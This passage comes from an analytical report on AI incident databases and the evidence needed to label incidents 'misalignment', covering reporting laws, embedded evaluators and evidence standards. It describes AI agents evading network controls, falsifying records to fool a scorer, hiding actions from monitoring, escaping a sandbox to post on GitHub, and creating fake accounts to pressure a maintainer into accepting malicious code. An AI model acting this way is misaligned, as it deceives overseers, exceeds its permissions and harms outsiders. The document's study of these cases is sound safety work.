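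OpenAI's evidence that training caused the attack is incomplete. The rate of cheating may have risen because rewards strengthened the habit, or because the model became better at finding loopholes. To tell these apart, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without the flawed tasks and run the same test. Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed tasks, in a simulation of this attack, shows only that such tasks can lead a Claude model to similar conduct. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims.

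An outside institute drew a stronger conclusion from less evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rates a group of incidents at Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 and lists goal misgeneralisation among the behaviours seen in them. Behaviour alone cannot establish goal misgeneralisation. The analysts acknowledge that a clearer assessment would need more detail, and they publish questions for developers and policymakers.

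METR's agreement with OpenAI was the main limit on its work. The NTSB could examine Uber's supervision of its drivers, but METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, even though that response was part of how the attack happened. According to OpenAI's report, a monitoring tool had raised an alert about agents' activity on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed signals, which it could report only because OpenAI had chosen to disclose them.

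OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, but METR could state whether the redactions affected its conclusions, and it reports no important undisclosed ones. The investigators admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. The NTSB doesn't have this worry, because a company cannot keep it out.

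### METR's list of agent incidents

METR also keeps a list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. The June 2026 version, which predates the attack on Hugging Face, had 44 entries.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies had shared with it | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models | 21 |
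| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

None of METR's 44 incidents came from the press. METR had a language model search public documents and kept every individual incident described in enough detail. It wanted cases in which the agent had clearly overstepped, whereas Shaffer Shane and colleagues designed their search of X to collect suspicions.

The list does not show which developer's models misbehave most. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 published cases because it wrote up its cases in detail, and 13 of them concern a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR also selected its own 18 cases, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions after a quick review. It warns that companies may have had much more severe incidents that they did not report or did not notice.

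METR scores each incident on two scales, overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid discovery). Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents managed to disable monitoring or erase evidence from the records, so the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case went further than anything on the June list.

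These scores measure conduct, and a column for training-level causes would be mostly empty. METR says even the published cases often contain very little information, which makes them hard to grade. The grader was Claude Opus 4.7, which itself appears in seven of the incidents. Access to transcripts gives METR better evidence than a newspaper has for using the word "knowingly", but not evidence about what caused the conduct.

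### What companies must report by law

A legal duty to report could produce records of incidents that no company would choose to publish. Four sets of rules in the European Union and the United States impose this duty on AI developers.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring | 15 days, or less for deaths and critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No duty to publish |
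| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents involving the most advanced models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
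| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety incidents, on lines similar to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports by that office |

Article 73 covers serious incidents, in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The company must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would help outsiders, who often cannot examine a faulty version because the company has withdrawn or replaced it, sometimes within days. But many incidents with chatbots and coding agents will fall outside Article 73, because the systems do not count as high-risk or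 the harm is too small.

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty under the AI Act to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Under the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, a report should include a root-cause analysis. The analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any failure or circumvention of safeguards.

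The two examples in that requirement, inputs and safeguards, are deployment-level causes. Training could count as a contributing factor, but the code does not name it. A company might therefore submit an analysis like xAI's account of Grok's old instructions, which described the prompt accurately but left out what the model contributed. The deadlines also favour causes that a company can find quickly, unlike the cause of OpenAI's goblins. The code allows for follow-up reports, including a final one after the company has resolved the incident, and these would be more likely to include a training-level cause.

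The AI Office can ask for much more than the report. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers the training data, the training methods and what they designed the model to optimise for, and the Office can request it. The Office can also evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access, including to source code. These powers are the closest equivalent for language models to the NTSB's. However, the Act grants them mainly for checking compliance and investigating large-scale risks, so the Office has no general duty to explain each incident and publish its findings.

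California's law covers a model's conduct as well as harm. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

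The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard that definition may be to apply. It happened during a test designed to measure hacking skills, not to elicit deception. The agents got around OpenAI's network controls and falsified parts of their records. But METR found that whenever they reasoned about falsifying records, they meant to fool the automatic scorer, and that they seldom considered deceiving people. Lawyers could disagree about whether this amounts to deceiving the developer and whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

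Under SB 53, a company's report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies for reporting, a short plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The last item is useful because press-based trackers rarely include internal incidents. The report need not explain why the model behaved as it did, so a state official who wanted to know which reward signal was at fault would have to ask separately.

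The public will learn even less, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, aggregated information, beginning in January 2027. If OpenAI filed a report on the Hugging Face attack, an incident database could not cite it. The summaries might provide a total to compare with the databases' counts, but members of the public can also report incidents to the office, so the total may mix developers' reports with complaints like those on X.

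### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators want to work inside companies before anything goes wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, and argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's technical report supports this argument. It states that the agents were already leaving messages for each other during training in May, and that the main model was a research prototype OpenAI never intended to release. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator.

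OpenAI tried the idea between 21 July and 11 August 2026, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood. They examined the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not state independently what OpenAI had cut, although METR had been able to describe the cuts in its Hugging Face report. The pilot shows that a few weeks inside a company can reveal weaknesses in its safeguards, but the evaluators did not investigate why any model misbehaved.

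In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both companies then signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic was the first to begin, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the terms. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can ask METR to remove information in a few categories, including customer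 data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may say what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

This access is a better basis for finding causes than a six-day visit with an agreed list of questions. In the auditing game, only the teams with inside access found the hidden objective. METR's researchers could in principle notice an odd habit in a new model, look for a matching pattern in the training tasks, and ask Anthropic's staff what the score had rewarded. For the strongest evidence, they would still need Anthropic to pay for a comparison model.

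Publishing a training-level cause could be difficult even then. Anthropic gives training information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to share publicly. It presents the evaluators as a solution, since they can see the information and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". The public might therefore read that METR agrees with Anthropic about a faulty reward, without seeing the reward. For an incident database, that would still be much stronger evidence than the company's statement alone, provided that METR had independently checked the cause and not just reviewed Anthropic's explanation.

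Most of the other evaluators have less freedom. According to UA.News, METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of three levels in Anthropic's scheme. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, whose experience as a victim might make it a useful critic.

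OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. It presented the agreements as the first phase of the embedded assessments it had pledged under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. The difference could matter for identifying causes, because the questions OpenAI engages an assessor to answer may not cover the model's training, as METR found in August.

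## What an entry needs before it can be labelled misalignment

Most incidents will never get an investigation like METR's. A coder with two news stories and perhaps a transcript still has to decide whether to enter "misalignment", and researchers disagree about how much evidence that label needs. Some want controlled tests or evidence from inside the developer. Others think a reliable record of what the system did is enough. Still others want coders to state how confident they are, or want databases to record the harm and leave the cause open.

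### Four answers

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a strong case for demanding more than incident reports. It compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which looked like evidence that she could combine words. But nobody had worked out how often she would produce a fitting pair of signs by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

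Incident reports overrepresent striking cases because people are more likely to pass them on. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which reportedly claimed to be blind so that a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie. Summerfield and colleagues advise researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs, compare it with a control condition, and find out whether it comes from pretraining, later training or the prompt.

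If databases adopted this standard, almost no entry based on press reports could carry the label. Summerfield and colleagues were writing about research papers and do not propose such a rule for databases. Some researchers thought the critique was too broad even for research. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research complains of "getting lumped in" with weaker studies, although Summerfield and colleagues had praised the controls in his own study. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of Anthropic's blackmail study, argues that AI capabilities change so quickly that the field will keep needing fast, less rigorous exploration as well as careful experiments.

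The critique also applies less well to databases because a database records events. Summerfield and colleagues mention a tennis player who calls a serve out when it was in. One bad call cannot show whether the player is a cheat, but an umpire can still rule that the serve was in. Likewise, an entry can record that a system broke an instruction once, without any claim about what the system usually does.

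Shaffer Shane and colleagues take roughly this position. Their list of behaviours defines misalignment as a single action that goes against the user's intentions or company policy, without mentioning training. The strongest version of the argument is that if an authentic record shows a system knowingly acting against its instructions, the conduct should be labelled misalignment, whatever its origin. Similarly, employers record that someone broke a rule before they know why. This approach is also fast and doesn't need the developer's cooperation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that an emergency response might need information within hours, much sooner than European rules require companies to report.

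In practice, the observatory's threshold is lower than this, since a post can count when an ordinary error is just the less plausible explanation. The argument is much better than the threshold, because showing that a system acted "knowingly" requires evidence that it had processed the instruction.

A coder who is unsure could state a level of confidence, as the AI Incident Database's "known" and "potential" marks already allow. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) separately rate their confidence that an autonomous agent acted and their confidence about why. They left out incidents known only from the press and grouped the remaining 18 into 16 rows. Their confidence about who acted is high in 13 rows, but their confidence about the reason is high in only one, which covers academic experiments on pricing.

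Separate ratings can remain usable when an explanation changes. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that when Anthropic withdrew its first account of Claude's break-ins, the explanation changed but the attribution to Claude did not. Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave the matplotlib case their highest score, but Lemieux and Abouzeid rate it low on both scales, because the agent's operator was anonymous and nobody outside could establish how much he had done himself. However, these ratings are easily lost when someone adds up the entries, as the OECD's summary of the observatory's figures showed.

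The most cautious option is to record the harm and leave the cause blank. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes a taxonomy from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that mainly does this. By 2024, coders had applied it to 214 incidents, recording whether each harm was tangible, such as an injury, or intangible, such as a violation of rights. The database's editors also host a taxonomy of causes, so they do not oppose recording causes in general. The strongest argument for leaving the cause blank is that later coders and software may copy a wrong entry.

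Coders who record only harm still have to make causal judgements. To include an incident, they must decide whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, which the editors admit is sometimes impossible to know. A record of harm can also omit the most important part of an incident. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person with no connection to the tests, who refused the code. An entry limited to harm would describe a near miss and leave out the deception.

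### Different meanings of the same word

The four answers conflict less than they seem to, because their supporters often have different claims in mind. Summerfield and colleagues mainly object to dispositional claims, which are about what models tend to do. Shaffer Shane and colleagues define misalignment by a single action, so theirs is a behavioural claim. Lemieux and Abouzeid's rating for the reason behind an incident can cover both training-origin claims and explanations based on the test environment.

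According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model is misaligned when it "acquires goals that conflict" with its developers' intentions. A model would carry a goal from one situation to another, so a single action cannot establish misalignment in this sense. Harry Mayne, an Oxford researcher quoted by Transformer, sets a similar condition for a narrower term: "Scheming requires intent."

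*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) uses the word in a different sense. The study used a language model to read news reports of incidents and identify traits in the AI system, such as being imaginative. The model then judged whether the incident would still have occurred if the system had shown the opposite trait, such as being practical. If the model judged that it would not, and workers preferred the opposite trait for that task, the study classified the cause as misaligned AI. A database that combined these labels with Shaffer Shane's would put an overly imaginative assistant in the same category as an agent that broke an explicit order.

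Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose separating three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does, functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has a harmful effect, and causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens. Causal evidence requires an intervention, such as removing the suspected cause and checking whether the behaviour stops. They find that readers often take words like "deception" as causal claims when the study has only behavioural evidence, and they want researchers to downgrade such claims unless they have causal evidence.

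The remaining disagreement is whether a behavioural claim should be labelled "misalignment" at all, since many readers will take the word to mean more. An entry can reduce this risk by specifying the kind of claim it makes, for example "misaligned action, behavioural claim only". A database that uses the word alone will probably mislead some readers, even if its coders were careful.

### The minimum evidence for each claim

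| Claim | Minimum evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | An authentic record of what the system did, the instructions in force, and what the people responsible intended | Whether the system would do it again, and why it did it |
| Dispositional | Repeated trials on the same model version, with varied prompts and tools and a published scoring rule | Whether the model acts the same way in ordinary use, and where the tendency came from |
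| Training-origin | Training records that show the suspected feature, and a comparison with a model trained without it | Whether other features of training contributed |

The behavioural claim needs evidence of what the people who set the agent's task intended, as well as what they instructed. In the AI Security Institute incident, according to a passage that Lemieux and Abouzeid quote, the agent had no specific instruction to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people. A coder who compared its conduct only with the written instructions might find no violation. The claim holds because the institute, which set the task, calls the agent's actions unsanctioned. In other cases, the only evidence of intentions may come from someone with a reason to deny responsibility, such as the operator of the matplotlib agent.

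The institute's researchers later collected good evidence for the dispositional claim too. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary of the agent's work that the scaffolding had made just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They added signs that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, then let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools. After about four edits, the model would usually say, if asked, that an attack was harmful and outside its task. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every trial.

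The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%, so the result supports the claim that the model sometimes attacks under this instruction, but not a precise rate.

These trials all began from one incident, so Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

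| Model | Trials with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The trials must use the model version involved in the incident, because an investigator who could test only Mythos 5.1, the successor, would have found the behaviour about 200 times less often and might have dismissed the original incident as a fluke. Simulated trials also have limits. The newer Claude models more often suspected that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say whether those models are better behaved or just better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its trials that its tools were returning invented results, which makes its 32% hard to interpret.

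A published scoring rule matters because the choice of rule alone can change the measured rate of misalignment. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of model answers with different automatic judges and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

To claim that a behaviour originated in training, an investigator needs records showing that the suspected feature was present when the developer trained this model, and a comparison showing that the feature can produce the behaviour. Training has many features, most of which may be harmless, so finding one in the records doesn't establish that it caused the behaviour. The comparison doesn't help if the model in the incident never encountered the feature. Ezell and colleagues provide a useful checklist for searching the records, which includes feedback that rewards a poor substitute for the real aim (such as human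 approval), strikes the wrong balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, or has been deliberately corrupted. To separate reward misspecification from goal misgeneralisation, the investigator also has to find out how the unwanted behaviour was scored during training, if it occurred there.

Järviniemi and colleagues did not have this evidence, even though they worked closely with Anthropic and could read the model's full reasoning. They suspect that training which favours finishing tasks contributed to the attack, but call their evidence "relatively indirect" because they lacked information about the training. Requiring a proven origin in training seems too strict for the word "misalignment" in general, because a government institute that had watched a model attack a stranger, and reproduced the attack many times, could not use the word. It is the right standard, though, for any label that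 names a training fault.

### Testing a label: "goal misgeneralization"

On 6 August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology published its analysis of three recent groups of incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. Its analysts had read accounts published by the companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. They wrote that goal misgeneralisation was an indicator "observed" in the Hugging Face case, citing OpenAI's description of a "hyperfocused" model. The model had used a great deal of computation and combined several methods of attack to solve one test.

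This description supports only part of the definition. It shows that the system was capable, but not what training had rewarded. The same single-minded conduct could come from reward misspecification or from instructions that did not make the limits clear. The analysts recognised the second possibility, since one of their open questions was what the prompts had said.

Their own reading of the incidents also fits the term poorly. They thought the agents were trying to complete their task, or to appear to, and were not pursuing a broader goal. An agent that pursues its assigned task by forbidden means may have learned the wrong goal, or it may have learned the right one and ignored the limits on how to reach it.

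The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a case in which the evidence supports the label "misalignment". Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Because the researchers had set the reward and knew that the coin had never moved during training, they could see that going to that location had also fitted the reward.

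The analysts mention one more incident at OpenAI. An internal model spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to post its results publicly on GitHub, despite explicit instructions to post them only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. This is good evidence for a claim about the model's behaviour, but a coder would need the training history to identify a cause in training.

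OpenAI's technical report, published almost three weeks after the analysis, contained information about training. Some of the conduct it described resulted from reward misspecification, while the messages between agents looked more like goal misgeneralisation. But the analysts had listed the collaboration between agents as an open question, not as a reason for the misalignment label. The label may therefore fit part of the incident, for reasons the analysts did not have when they used it.

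They could reasonably reply that they were using "goal misgeneralisation" as a warning sign. Their framework defines indicators as behaviours that would be concerning if observed, and lists goal misgeneralisation alongside deception and unauthorised resource acquisition. If they waited for training records, the warning would come too late to be useful. They could add that their rating doesn't depend on the term. They placed the incidents at Level 2 because the incidents had moved beyond the test environment and all involved unauthorised resource acquisition.

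This argument defends the rating well, but it is weaker support for the term "goal misgeneralisation". If the rating does not need the term, the analysts could have written that the agents exceeded the limits of their task, and the warning would have been just as strong. The term already has a technical meaning that concerns training. A researcher searching for examples of it would find the Hugging Face attack, and a developer who believed the label might add new training tasks while leaving a faulty scoring program in place.

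### Wrong labels and missing labels

How sure a coder should be depends on which mistake would do more damage. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, W the cost of applying the label wrongly, and M the cost of withholding it when it is right. Applying the label has the lower expected cost when

p > W / (W + M)

Suppose that missing a true case of an agent breaking its instructions is three times as bad as recording a false one. The coder should then apply the label if p, the probability that the agent broke its instructions, is above 25%. If a wrong label is three times as bad as a missing one, p has to exceed 75%. These ratios are invented, but they separate how likely a violation is from how likely it must be to justify the label. Summerfield and colleagues object to people who accept weaker evidence of scheming because scheming would be catastrophic, and they warn that this leads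 to groupthink. A possible catastrophe makes a missed case worse, which lowers the threshold for acting, but it does not change p.

Wrong labels can harm AI safety work as well as a company's reputation. After *Lessons from a Chimp* came out, David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, claimed it showed that tests for scheming rested on "a flawed methodology". But Summerfield and colleagues had argued for better research because they take the risk seriously. Every label that proves wrong gives critics like Sacks another reason to dismiss correct ones. Gupta and colleagues add that overclaiming can draw limited safety resources away from real problems.

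Withholding the label can also do harm. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. They argue that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring, follow-up investigation and incident reporting, as long as nobody describes it as settled. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) similarly recommends a low threshold for companies reporting concerning behaviour by models they use internally, because the aim is to find warning signs as well as confirmed misalignment. A database can do the same by including doubtful incidents without labelling them misalignment.

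Operators and users can act on a behavioural claim at once, so a missing label may expose them to a repeat of the incident. A claim about training origin is mostly useful to the developer, who already has access to the evidence. Outsiders therefore lose less by waiting for proof of a training fault, and a wrong guess could lead researchers to attempt the wrong repair. Regulators are an exception because they may need to know whether a fault affects a company's other models, but they can usually find out by testing those models repeatedly, without knowing the fault's origin.

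A rule that required the developer's evidence for every label would also let developers decide what the database contains. Suppose two companies each have 100 reported incidents, 20 of which are truly misalignment. One publishes its instructions and logs for all of them, and the other publishes nothing. The database would then show 20 cases for the first company and none for the second. Real collections are probably already distorted in this way. In Lemieux and Abouzeid's table, 13 of the 16 rows concern only OpenAI or Anthropic, and much of the evidence comes from those companies' own disclosures. Other developers may have had fewer incidents or disclosed less.

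Developers have less power to stop others from verifying the behavioural claim, because a user often has the whole conversation and knows what she asked for, and an operator has its own system prompt. A developer can obstruct tests of the dispositional claim by withdrawing the model version, and it can block verification of the training-origin claim by disclosing nothing about training.

If a company does not release a log, a coder can treat that as weak evidence that the log would not clear the model. Suppose a company would release a log 60% of the time if it cleared the model, but only 20% of the time if it did not. The company would then withhold 40% of the logs that clear the model and 80% of those that do not, so withholding a log doubles the odds that it would not clear the model. Starting from even odds, that probability rises to 67%. This is far from proof, and a company might also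 withhold a log because of a lawsuit or a customer's privacy.

The entry should therefore leave the cause open, but record when the database's staff asked for the instructions and the log, and whether the company replied. Readers could then tell a cause that nobody has looked for from one that the company has declined to discuss.
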